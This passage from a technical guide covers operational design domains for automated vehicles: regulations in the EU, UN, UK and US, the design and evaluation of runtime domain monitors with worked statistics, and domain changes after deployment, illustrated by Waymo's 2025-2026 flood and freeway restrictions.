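Salvi and colleagues don't claim that this is acceptable. Their method compares the result with a limit the user must choose, and a safety expert reviews the difference. In the case study, however, they chose which clouds to retain without setting a limit. A cloud counted as reliable if its rule predicted no miss, even though a large share of its images could still contain misses.

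The assumption that every miss causes a crash is extremely cautious. In the system described, the tracking software retains a detected car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and a crash follows only after five more misses. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be 0.23185¹⁴, or about one in 800 million, and the vehicle would crash once in roughly 10 million hours. Misses in consecutive images are far from independent, so the true rate probably lies between the rates these two assumptions give. That range is too wide to support any decision. Narrowing it requires counting runs of misses in continuous video, but this dataset consisted of separate images.

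Two other problems make the figure too low. First, the calculation weights each cloud's miss rate by its share of all the images, including those in the excluded clouds, so the retained clouds' weights add up to less than 1. In the held-out data, 87% of images fell inside the domain. If the same share of training images did, the miss rate inside the domain would be 0.23185/0.87, or 27%, and the vehicle would crash 21 times an hour.

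The safety case also relies on evidence from the same images used to shape the clouds. Salvi and colleagues expected the share of hazardous misses in held-out images to be at most 0.051%, but their test of an on-board monitor implies about 0.5%, roughly ten times as high.

The study demonstrates a method, but no one should deploy a vehicle in the resulting domain. The method is useful because a reviewer can see exactly which number makes the result unacceptable. A developer using it would need to replace the single values with ranges, set a limit on misses before choosing the clouds, and confirm the written domain on new drives with the complete vehicle.

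### What the rules require in late 2026

The most detailed official guidance comes from the EU. The application form in the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles has an entry for the ODD and its boundary conditions. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a non-binding guide from the Commission's research centre, says the manufacturer may decide how to define the ODD but must justify its choice to the approval authority. Test results could be part of that justification.

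The regulation discourages manufacturers from declaring conditions without evidence. The authority chooses combinations of test parameters, and the manufacturer must demonstrate that the vehicle remains under safe control in any untested condition that may occur inside the ODD. A manufacturer that had declared the 24 combinations from the YOLOv5 case would have to justify all of them. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the evidence must also cover the actual locations in the ODD, and adding a location requires an amendment to the approval.

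EU law defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A vehicle limited to fair weather therefore cannot be compared with people who drive in all weather. The manufacturer must make the comparison for the ODD overall and for each safety-relevant scenario.

The EU rules do less to stop a developer from shrinking the domain to avoid difficult tests. The authority leaves out any standard test scenario that lies outside the ODD, so a narrower ODD means fewer tests. However, the tests must confirm that the vehicle doesn't disrupt traffic, for example by blocking the lane with too many emergency stops. This gives an authority grounds to object to a domain that the vehicle exits often, but the guidance sets no maximum number.

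The rules originally limited automated valet parking to "predefined parking facilities", but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them to refer to parking within an ODD. This change seems to leave more room for a domain described by attributes, such as ramp gradient and lighting, although the guidance on actual locations still applies.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives the manufacturer less freedom. As DGITM quotes it, the ODD consists of conditions "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation". The regulation sets outer limits, including a top speed of 130 km/h, and the manufacturer declares an ODD inside them. The manufacturer should narrow that ODD if test results are poor, but can't extend it beyond the limits even if they are good.

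A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, number 185, is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but in July the UN opened an objection period that runs until the end of January 2027.

The parallel global technical regulation serves countries, such as the United States, that don't use the UN's approval system. The law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), lists what manufacturers must describe: geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users. Foretellix, which sells testing software, writes in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that Regulation 185 requires the manufacturer to document how it selected test scenarios and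 tie the selection to the ODD.

Both UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation. This suits an inferred domain, because the manufacturer can present the derivation as part of its argument, but the manufacturer must also propose and defend the failure limit. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an accompanying guidance document for the forum's November 2026 session. The document explains how to provide evidence but creates no new obligations.

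Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally in the locations and circumstances intended for it. Test results are direct evidence of whether a vehicle meets the second condition. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

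The US federal government doesn't approve automated driving systems before sale. Voluntary 2017 guidance from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, encourages companies to document the ODD and how they tested the system within it. In October 2026, NHTSA submitted a list of possible chapters for a new document to a UN working group. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the list includes chapters on the safety case, validation and system capabilities, but none named after the ODD.

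California's deployment rules, which the state adopted in 2018 and proposed to revise in 2025, require a manufacturer to state the operational design domain (ODD) in its permit application and certify that the vehicle can't drive autonomously outside it. The manufacturer must also identify common conditions, such as snow, fog or wet roads, in which the vehicle can't operate or can't operate reliably. Measured failure rates would be the natural evidence for that list.

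### Whether a measured domain is acceptable

None of these provisions addresses or forbids a domain derived from test results. Most define the ODD by what the system is designed for. A recent proposal for the UN guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, keeps this wording, defining the ODD as the conditions under which a feature "is designed to operate". A manufacturer can still adopt all or part of a measured region as the domain it designs for.

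DGITM discusses the idea more directly and is wary of it. It accepts that defining an ODD from a system's capabilities is consistent with the concept, and notes that developers refine the ODD throughout validation. But if each system's abilities determine the attributes of its ODD, those attributes will be hard to standardise. One system might recognise a pedestrian mainly by speed and another mainly by size, and a road authority couldn't match either description to a route. A detailed list of the hazards a system can handle would also reveal its detection abilities, which manufacturers guard as trade secrets. And if the list determined when a driver had to take over, the driver would have to know what was on it.

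DGITM therefore recommends describing roads, visibility and traffic in the ODD, and leaving hazards and the vehicle's responses to scenario tests. In the cut-in example, the speed limit and the wet road could appear in the ODD, while the gap another driver leaves would belong in a scenario.

This is a good argument against letting a learning method invent the attributes, but test results can still set the limits. Developers can use standard attributes, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour, and use tests to determine whether the limit is 4 or 10. The evidence doesn't have to be public either. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer can keep confidential analysis on its own premises, as long as the authority can inspect it and the manufacturer keeps it for ten years after production ends.

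## Building and evaluating a runtime domain monitor

A written domain protects people only if the vehicle detects when it is about to leave that domain. Some limits are easy to check because the vehicle tracks its position, speed and the time. Others depend on conditions it can't measure. Suppose the campus shuttle's domain excludes icy roads, but the shuttle has only a rain sensor and an air thermometer. It needs a domain monitor, an on-board function that uses those readings to infer whether the road may be icy.

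The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as the earlier one excluding rain below 4°C. A learned monitor can combine more signals and account for how they have changed over time. The University of Waterloo thesis *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* argues that existing work lacks both a direct quantitative expression of the ODD and a general strategy to monitor systems that rely on learning.

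### What the sensors leave open

In a talk on the problem, Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, separates the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings from what the monitor can observe. Several true states *s* can produce the same observation *o*, so the monitor has to average over them:

risk given o = Σₛ P(s) × P(o | s) × r(s) / P(o)

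Here P(s) is how often a state occurs, P(o | s) is the chance of the observation in that state, P(o) is how often the observation occurs overall, and r(s) is the risk in that state. The monitor raises an alarm when the result exceeds a set limit. Torfah's formula leaves out the division by P(o). With a fixed limit, the monitor could then miss a dangerous observation just because it was rare.

Suppose it is raining at 2°C, and one road in ten is icy in such weather. If the shuttle stops too late in 5% of encounters on ice and 0.1% on other wet roads, the risk is

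0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.59%

With a risk limit of 0.5%, the monitor raises an alarm. At 8°C, if only one road in 1,000 is icy, the risk is about 0.1%, so it raises no alarm.

Nine in ten of the alarms at 2°C will occur on roads that aren't icy. No learning method can avoid this if the monitor has only those two readings, because they are the same on icy and ice-free roads. A road thermometer would help, and so might a longer temperature history, since rain at 2°C is more likely to freeze after a night at −8°C than after a mild one.

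### Learning a monitor from simulated failures

Torfah and Seshia's method in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* learns such a monitor without access to the inner workings of the driving system. The method uses sequences of observations and has six steps:

1. Simulate the complete system across a wide range of conditions.
2. Label each run by whether the safety requirement held.
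3. Train a monitor to predict the label from signals that the real vehicle can observe.
4. Search for counterexamples, which are runs where the monitor's prediction is wrong.
5. Add these runs to the training data and train the monitor again.
6. Once the search finds few new errors, run a conformance test, which compares the monitor's predictions with the outcomes of fresh runs.

The search uses VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for designing and analysing systems with learned components. Torfah, Junges and colleagues present it in the tutorial *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*. The group's driving case study involves a neural network that estimates a car's distance from the lane centre. The network learned from 99,000 images, all from a restricted range of weather and times of day, so its domain could easily be narrower than the range of conditions on the road.

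Counterexamples can also show that a monitor lacks a signal it needs. Suppose the shuttle's monitor raises an alarm in rain below 3°C. The search finds a run at 4°C, after a freezing night, in which the shuttle slides but the monitor raises no alarm. It also finds a run at 2°C, after a warm week, in which the monitor raises an alarm but the shuttle stops normally. No limit on the current temperature alone classifies both runs correctly. If the developers add the lowest temperature of the past 12 hours as an input, the monitor can distinguish the two runs.

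*EvoEye* (2026) describes a similar loop for driving systems, in which the current monitor's weaknesses guide the search for new scenarios within a limited budget of simulation time. It notes that extra data can't substantially improve a monitor with too little capacity, such as a fixed rule. But simpler monitors are easier to review. Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, uses decision trees, which an engineer can read branch by branch.

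Like any estimate of a failure rate, the conformance test needs runs drawn at random, not the ones the search selected. Hoeffding's inequality, a common bound for such tests, gives the number of runs needed to estimate the monitor's error rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the developers need about 18,400 runs.

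A monitor can have a low error rate across all runs and still miss every exit from the domain. If the system leaves its domain in 1% of runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right in the other 99%. Developers should therefore calculate separate error rates for runs with an exit and runs without one. They should also check the simulated sensors against the real ones, because a monitor trained on a perfect simulated thermometer may react late if the real one lags by several minutes.

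The Berkeley group later extended the method to ensembles of monitors and derived a bound on an ensemble's error that falls exponentially with the number of monitors. If five monitors were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong 0.9% of the time. But monitors that use the same sensors often fail together, as when all five lack a road thermometer and can miss the same patch of ice.

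### Restricting the domain while driving

A vehicle can sometimes avoid a full exit from its operating domain by limiting what it does. In 2018, Colwell, Phan and colleagues proposed a safety concept in which the vehicle restricts its own operating domain at runtime. For example, a vehicle with a dirty sensor might continue at a lower speed instead of stopping at once.

Suppose a vehicle reacts in 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s². If it must be able to stop within its detection range *d*, its speed *v* has to satisfy

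v + v²/8 ≤ d

With a sensing range of 60 m, the vehicle can drive at up to 66 km/h. If fog or dirt cuts the range to 20 m, the limit falls to 33 km/h. Slowing down is usually less disruptive than stopping in a lane, and it reduces the number of domain exits that need the full fallback.

Each restricted domain needs its own test evidence. Developers can't assume that a vehicle with a dirty lidar is safe at 33 km/h just because one with a clean lidar is, since dirt might also hide objects at close range. The vehicle must also estimate how far its detection range has fallen, which may be hard with the affected sensor alone.

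Another option is to switch controllers. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) train monitors for systems with several learned controllers. As their *Poster Abstract* explains, averaging the controllers or letting them vote can dilute their individual strengths, so the monitor selects the controller best suited to current conditions. If none is good enough, the vehicle still needs a fallback.

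### How early the alarm must come

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to act:

warning time needed = time to confirm + time for handover + time to stop

Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Its monitor needs 2 s to confirm a change, the human gets 10 s to take over, and the car then brakes gently at 2 m/s² if there is no response. Braking takes 12.5 s, so the alarm must come 24.5 s, or 456 m, before the car leaves its operating domain. A Level 4 car doesn't wait for a human, which reduces the warning time to 14.5 s and the distance to 206 m. Reaching a hard shoulder or a car park could take much longer.

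The map shows a fixed boundary, such as a tunnel entrance, well in advance. For gradual changes, the monitor has to extrapolate. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* predicts future states from past ones with a Taylor expansion, which uses the current rate of change and how that rate is changing. It also derives an upper bound for the prediction.

Suppose visibility readings taken ten seconds apart are 300 m, 260 m and 200 m, and the domain ends at 100 m. Visibility fell by 6 m/s over the last interval, and a straight line at that rate reaches the limit in 16.7 s. But the fall is getting faster. With the second term of the expansion, the prediction after *t* seconds is

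200 − 6t − 0.1t²

which reaches 100 m in 13.6 s. The straight line suggests that the Level 4 car has about 2 s to spare, while the better estimate shows that it should already have started to stop.

Developers can allow for this by placing the alarm threshold inside the domain. If visibility can fall by up to 8 m/s and the car needs 14.5 s, it should raise the alarm when visibility is 116 m above the limit. This margin makes the usable domain smaller and doesn't help with sudden exits, such as when mud covers a camera. For these, developers have to show by testing that the vehicle remains safe outside its domain for as long as the fallback takes.

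### Counting exits and alarms

Four measures describe how well a monitor works in use:

- **Missed exits** are departures for which no alarm came early enough. If the vehicle needs 14.5 s, an alarm 5 s before the exit counts as a miss. Developers should report misses both as a share of exits and per hour, because missing 10% of exits is far more serious if the vehicle leaves its domain twice an hour than if it does so twice a year.
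- **False alarms** are alarms while the vehicle is inside its domain that no exit follows within a stated time. The useful figure is the number per hour of driving inside the domain.
- **Warning time** runs from the alarm to the exit. Its average hides late alarms, so developers should report a low percentile, such as the time that 95% of alarms exceed.
- **Availability** is the share of driving time inside the domain during which the automated function can be used.

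Research papers often report errors per frame instead, and these are hard to interpret. A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds low. But at ten frames a second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so 36 of them will be false positives. The number of alarms depends on how these frames cluster. Suppose each alarm suspends automated driving for a minute:

| Pattern of the 36 frames | False alarms per hour of automated driving | Availability |
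|---|---|---|
| All separate | 36 | 63% |
| Three runs of 12 frames | 3 | 95% |
| One run of 36 frames | 1 | 98% |

Developers can suppress isolated errors by requiring three positive frames in a row before raising an alarm. If errors in different frames were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every 28,000 hours. If errors come in runs of 12, the rule removes none of the three false alarms per hour. It also delays every correct alarm by 0.2 s.

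Requiring a change to last longer before the monitor reports an exit removes more false alarms, but it also adds delay and can hide real exits. If a domain ends when lane lines disappear for five seconds, the monitor should ignore a one-second gap, but a monitor that waits ten seconds will report every exit late.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Salvi and colleagues tested the fuzzy rules behind their written domain as an on-board monitor. They scored it with three measures from an existing framework. For a monitor that watches an object detector, these are:

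- safety gain, the share of images with a detector error that the monitor catches
- residual hazard, the share of images with a detector error that the monitor misses
- availability cost, the share of images without a detector error on which the monitor raises an alarm

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate the detector would have without a monitor. The framework can also count only the errors that matter for safety. In this test, the hazardous misses were again failures to detect stopped cars.

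The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows what share of the hazardous misses each monitor caught.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Hazardous misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 40% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 38% |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 23% |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 85% |
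| Fuzzy rules | 0.0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0% |

The fuzzy monitor raised an alarm on about 3% of images, and none of these contained a hazardous miss. Its safety gain was therefore zero, while the random monitor had a gain of 0.0015.

Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that their fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors while maintaining availability. Their results support the availability claim, since the monitor's availability cost was by far the lowest. The results contradict the safety claim, at least for the misses that could cause a crash, because the monitor's residual hazard was the highest of the five.

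They argue that a monitor can gain little in a domain where the detector is already reliable. That would explain a small gain for every monitor, but not why the fuzzy monitor caught none of the remaining hazardous misses. A small loss of availability isn't enough to show that a monitor is useful, because a monitor that never raises an alarm causes no loss.

The table is consistent with a total of only 10 to 13 hazardous misses, depending on the row, which limits the evidence for or against any monitor. The error rate without a monitor should be the same in every row, but it varies from 0.38% to 0.57%, so the monitors may not all have been tested on the same images. If the fuzzy monitor caught none of 13 hazardous misses, it catches at most 21% of such misses, at 95% confidence. It could be slightly useful, but it can't be a good monitor for this hazard.

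The neural network's 85% is no more impressive. It raised an alarm on 77% of images, and a monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch at least 11 of 13 hazardous misses about 40% of the time. A fair baseline for any monitor is a random one that raises alarms equally often.

By that standard, the fuzzy monitor did somewhat better on ordinary misses, which include objects that pose no danger. About 55% of its alarms were correct, while 41% of images contained a miss. But it caught only 4% of these misses.

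The benchmark also doesn't test exit detection. Salvi and colleagues assume that a separate monitor reports exits, and they aimed to test only on images from inside the domain. The test uses single images, so it can't measure how long a warning would last or how many alarms would occur per hour of driving.

### What remains at a tolerable false-alarm rate

Continuous driving data allow a more realistic evaluation. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskMonitor-G, a monitor for driving models that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. It uses the model's internal signals and predictions for other road users to estimate whether the plan will lead to a collision within three seconds. In the recorded drives, a plan counted as a collision if it came within 1 m of another road user.

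The monitor had an AUROC of about 90% for all four driving models in the test. This means that, given a random colliding plan and a random safe plan, it would rate the colliding one as riskier about 90% of the time.

The results look much weaker when counted as events. Xiong and colleagues combined consecutive colliding plans into one episode and consecutive alarms into one alarm. They counted an episode as detected if an alarm came during it or in the three seconds before it.

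| False alarms | Collision episodes detected |
|---|---|
| One every 2 minutes | 34–54% |
| One every 30 seconds | 71–84% |

Even with 30 false alarms an hour, the monitor missed about half of the episodes. Xiong and colleagues had only 50 minutes of driving, so they could not measure performance at one false alarm an hour. If a monitor had raised no false alarms in that time, they could have concluded only that its rate was below 3.6 an hour, at 95% confidence.

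The monitor helped more in simulated emergencies. When an alarm made the car brake to a standstill, the collision rate of one driving model fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. A simple rule that checked whether the planned path overlapped the predicted positions of other road users reduced it to 33.3%. But every scenario was dangerous, so the test couldn't measure the harm from unnecessary braking.

Between 11% and 21% of the collisions in the recorded drives involved an object that the driving model had not detected. For one model, the monitor caught few of these collisions at a false-positive rate of 10%. A monitor that relies on the driving model's outputs can miss what the model misses, so a domain monitor should have some independent inputs, such as a rain sensor or a map.

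*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied when people switch driver assistance on and off, using a dataset of 205 hours of everyday driving by 173 drivers. In the main test, models used five seconds of data to predict whether the driver would take back control within the next three seconds. At one false alarm an hour, the best model predicted 28% of these takeovers. The median warning was 3 s, the longest the test allowed and too short for either motorway car in the earlier example. The best model for predicting when drivers would switch assistance on caught only 7% of cases.

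The models detected takeovers mostly from signs that the driver was already acting. When the researchers withheld the pedal and steering signals and ended each window at least a second before the driver intervened, the models detected at most 2% of takeovers at the same false-alarm rate. Longer windows, up to 60 s, and more complex models barely improved the underlying scores.

A domain monitor can appear more accurate than it is in the same way. If its inputs include a flag that the fallback system sets, or the sharp braking that follows a loss of grip, it may recognise an exit from the domain that has already happened. Developers should remove such signals, or require each prediction to come early enough to give the necessary warning time before the exit.

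Both studies predict events related to domain exits rather than the exits themselves. A model can plan a path that leads to a collision while well inside its domain, and a driver may take over just to leave the motorway. Domain exits may be easier to predict when they depend on a map or slowly changing weather, and harder when they depend on black ice. The results therefore can't be used to estimate a domain monitor's miss rate, but they are a good reason to distrust a high per-frame score until someone has also counted the events the monitor missed.

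### A test protocol

Developers can test a domain monitor in these steps:

1. Fix the monitor, its threshold and the software version. Define how long a condition must last to count as an exit, how much warning the vehicle needs, and when nearby alarms count as one.
2. Determine the true conditions with instruments that the monitor doesn't use. For the shuttle, a road thermometer on the test vehicle could show when the surface was freezing.
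3. Replay complete held-out drives from inside the domain and count false alarms per hour. To show a rate below one in ten hours with 95% confidence, the developers need 30 hours without a false alarm, or about 47 hours with one.
4. Stage exits on a track and in simulation. Test each kind separately, including map boundaries, gradual weather changes, sudden glare and sensor faults. As with the earlier road tests, 59 independent successes put the miss rate for that kind below 5%.
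5. Add hard cases on both sides of the boundary, such as rain just above and just below the limit, and report them separately.
6. Compare the monitor with a random one that raises as many alarms, and with a simple rule based on the same sensors.
7. Let the alarms trigger the real fallback, and check that the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition in time.

Step 3 requires drives from the intended service, in the usual mix of conditions. Few of these drives will include exits, so step 4 must create them. The developers must then use fleet records, weather data and maps to estimate how often each kind of exit would occur in use.

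### Choosing the operating point

A lower threshold catches more exits but raises more false alarms, each of which triggers a fallback with its own risk. For each threshold, developers can add the two kinds of harm:

harm per hour = missed exits per hour × harm per missed exit + fallbacks per hour × harm per fallback

Both correct and false alarms trigger fallbacks. Suppose a vehicle leaves its domain once every ten hours, and that harm results from one in 100 exits the monitor misses and one in 10,000 fallbacks. Suppose also that each false alarm suspends automated driving for five minutes.

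| Alarm threshold | Exits missed | False alarms per hour | Availability | Harmful events per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 5 | 71% | 53 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.2 | 98% | 13 |
| High | 40% | 0.01 | 99.9% | 41 |
| No monitor | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100 |

The medium threshold causes the least harm. The low one catches more exits, but nearly all of its harm comes from unnecessary stops. If the developers made stopping safe enough that only one fallback in a million caused harm, the low threshold would become the safest, with about 2.5 harmful events. Its availability would still be only 71%, which few operators would accept.

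The harm figures will be uncertain, so developers should check whether the same threshold remains best across the plausible range of each figure. They should choose the threshold using different drives from those in the final test. They also need to set a minimum for availability and a maximum for missed exits of each kind, because a monitor that never recognises ice can still have a low total harm. If no threshold meets all these limits, they need a better sensor, a safer fallback or a domain whose boundary the vehicle can recognise earlier.

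## Changing the domain after deployment

An inferred domain holds only for the version of the vehicle that developers tested. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), an ODD is a property of one particular vehicle system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. Recalls can also be limited to certain versions. When the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) defined the defective product as the driving software released before 7 November 2024.

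Retraining can improve a model's average while creating a new weakness inside the approved domain. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector exclude rainy nights, retrain the model and measure these miss rates:

| Conditions | Share of driving | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 63% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Day, rain | 21% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Night, dry | 16% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
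| Whole domain | 100% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The new version is better on average but exceeds the 2% limit on dry nights.

### Which old evidence still counts

Old evidence still counts if the update could not have changed the result. Developers can sort their evidence in four steps:

1. List every difference between the versions, including training data, sensors, planner and maps.
2. For each piece of evidence, note which parts of the system produced it.
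3. Keep the evidence that involves no changed part, rerun the tests that can be rerun, and discard the other results.
4. Repeat the final test on the complete vehicle, and restrict the new version to the conditions in which it passes.

For two common updates, the sorting might look like this:

| Evidence | Retrained detector, same camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of rain and darkness | Keep | Keep |
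| Braking distances | Keep | Keep |
| Recorded images | Replay through the new detector | Record new ones |
| Simulated performance boundary | Rerun | Check the simulated camera, then rerun |
| Buffer for the simulator's error | Check with new paired tests | Measure again |
| Thresholds for declining inputs, and the domain monitor | Recalibrate and retest | Recalibrate and retest |
| Final test of the whole vehicle | Repeat | Repeat |

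Replay works best when developers compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old detector missed 15 of 1,500 pedestrians on dry nights and the new one misses 38, including 31 that the old one detected. The new detector also finds eight that the old one missed. If both versions were equally good and the cases were independent, a split at least this lopsided towards new misses would occur about once in 7,000 comparisons. The developers can also inspect the 31 new misses for something they have in common.

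### Learning about conditions the vehicle avoids

Operators often want to expand a vehicle's operating domain. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* gives reasons such as gaining new customers or deploying in Europe a system assured for Japan. The vehicle's own records provide little evidence for expansion because it drives only within its current domain. For example, a fleet that stops running when rain exceeds 4 mm/h can operate for years without making a trip at 6 mm/h.

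Field data also tend to shrink a domain, because failures can reveal that a condition was wrongly included, but a vehicle that never drives in an excluded condition can't collect the successes that would show it was wrongly excluded. Suppose a vehicle makes 1,000 trips a year in each of 100 conditions, and every trip has an acceptable 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. If the operator permanently excludes a condition after one failure, it will have excluded about 63 of the 100 after ten years, even though all of them are equally safe.

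Developers therefore have to deliberately collect evidence from outside the domain. One way is shadow operation, in which the new software calculates what it would do while a human or the approved version drives. This exposes nobody to the new software's mistakes, and ordinary cars can run it in heavy rain. But the software never controls the vehicle, so the test is open-loop and better suited to evaluating perception than driving. Running shadow software on the robotaxi itself also provides no evidence about weather that keeps the robotaxi parked.

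Supervised driving tests the whole system on real roads, with a trained driver ready to intervene. It is expensive, and other road users share the risk. The driver may also intervene before anyone knows whether the vehicle would have handled the situation safely, so developers need to reconstruct those moments in simulation.

Simulation can cover any condition without danger, but it is least trustworthy in a proposed extension, where developers have few or no real tests to check it against. Developers can sensibly use simulation first to find likely failures, then shadow operation to check perception, and finally supervised driving to decide whether to extend the domain. They should keep these results separate from those for the existing domain. Bolovinou (2022) describes such a separation in the Hi-Drive project, which tests performance in a nominal ODD and availability in an extended ODD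 with more challenging conditions.

### Updating the domain online

The 2024 method by Salvi and colleagues updates a domain using "fuzzy behaviour oracles". In software testing, an oracle is a way to decide whether a system behaved correctly, and "fuzzy" again means that conditions belong to categories by degrees. The method helps engineers write conditional ODD statements. For a lane-change assistant, such a statement might exclude lane changes in rain when a car behind is approaching quickly.

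Salvi and colleagues report a "55% improvement in scalability" for their own lane-change assistant, but they do not define scalability in the abstract. The domain became broader, so the 55% could refer to the number of conditions, the share of condition space or something else. None of these would measure the failure rate in the added part of the domain, so the figure is not evidence that the extension was safe.

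An online method also learns from the fleet's one-sided data. If it extended the domain by itself, the vehicle would soon be driving in a domain that no regulator had approved. The method is better suited to proposing extensions for people to review. It could shrink the domain immediately, because the vehicle would stay inside the approved domain.

### Twenty reviews

Every review of a proposed extension is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe extension. If developers independently review 20 unsafe proposals, the chance of approving at least one is

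1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With one review a month, this takes less than two years.

As with repeated attempts at a final test, developers can limit the total by dividing a 5% error budget among the reviews. Each of 20 planned reviews may then use 0.25%, and for a 1% limit on the failure rate, each extension needs 597 independent tests without a failure instead of 299. If nobody knows how many reviews there will be, the developers can allow review number *k* a share of

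5% / (k(k + 1))

These shares never add up to more than 5%. The first extension would need 368 tests without a failure, the tenth 766 and the twentieth 900.

Developers may also want to check a single extension's results as they arrive. Repeated checks raise the chance of error in an ordinary test, but a sequential test allows for them. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 1% and the developers expect about 0.2%. They start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 0.998/0.99 (about 1.008) after each pass and by 0.002/0.01 (0.2) after each failure. If the true failure rate is 1% or higher, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often they check. They can approve the extension once the score reaches 20, which takes 373 passes if there are no failures and about 200 more for each failure. If the extension's share of an error budget is 0.25%, they would wait for a score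 of 400 instead.

Contracting the domain should require much less evidence than expanding it, because a wrong contraction mainly reduces service, provided it doesn't add many exits from the domain. Suppose the vehicle fails twice in its first 20 trips in a newly added condition. At a failure rate of 1%, two or more failures would occur only 1.7% of the time. The operator should suspend driving in that condition at once, even though adding it took at least 373 tests. Restoring it should take as much evidence as adding it did. Each contraction also needs a plan for retesting, or the domain will keep shrinking.

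### Waymo's floods and freeways

Waymo both expanded and restricted its domain in 2025 and 2026. On 21 November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let it expand to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The approval also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved the updated passenger safety plan nine months later, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). At the time, Waymo claimed that its vehicles had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is an average over its existing service, so it can't show how the vehicles would perform in Sacramento.

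A flood triggered the first contraction. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected the water as potentially impassable and drove on at reduced speed. A domain based on how well the vehicle detects water would therefore have included this road. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

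The new boundary was still too wide. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and vehicles driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). In November, it paused service in San Francisco after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026).

Waymo narrowed its freeway domain, widened it and then had to narrow it again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, began updating the software on 16 June and began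 reopening freeways on 25 June. The report describes the software changes but gives no test results to justify the reopening.

Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 vehicles entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October. Three of them entered on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating scope to reduce exposure to closures. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, dates an incursion by three vehicles to 5 November. If both reports describe the same event, it happened before the change.

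On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from California's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted the latest incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective actions. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets but continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, while the remedy was still unfinished.

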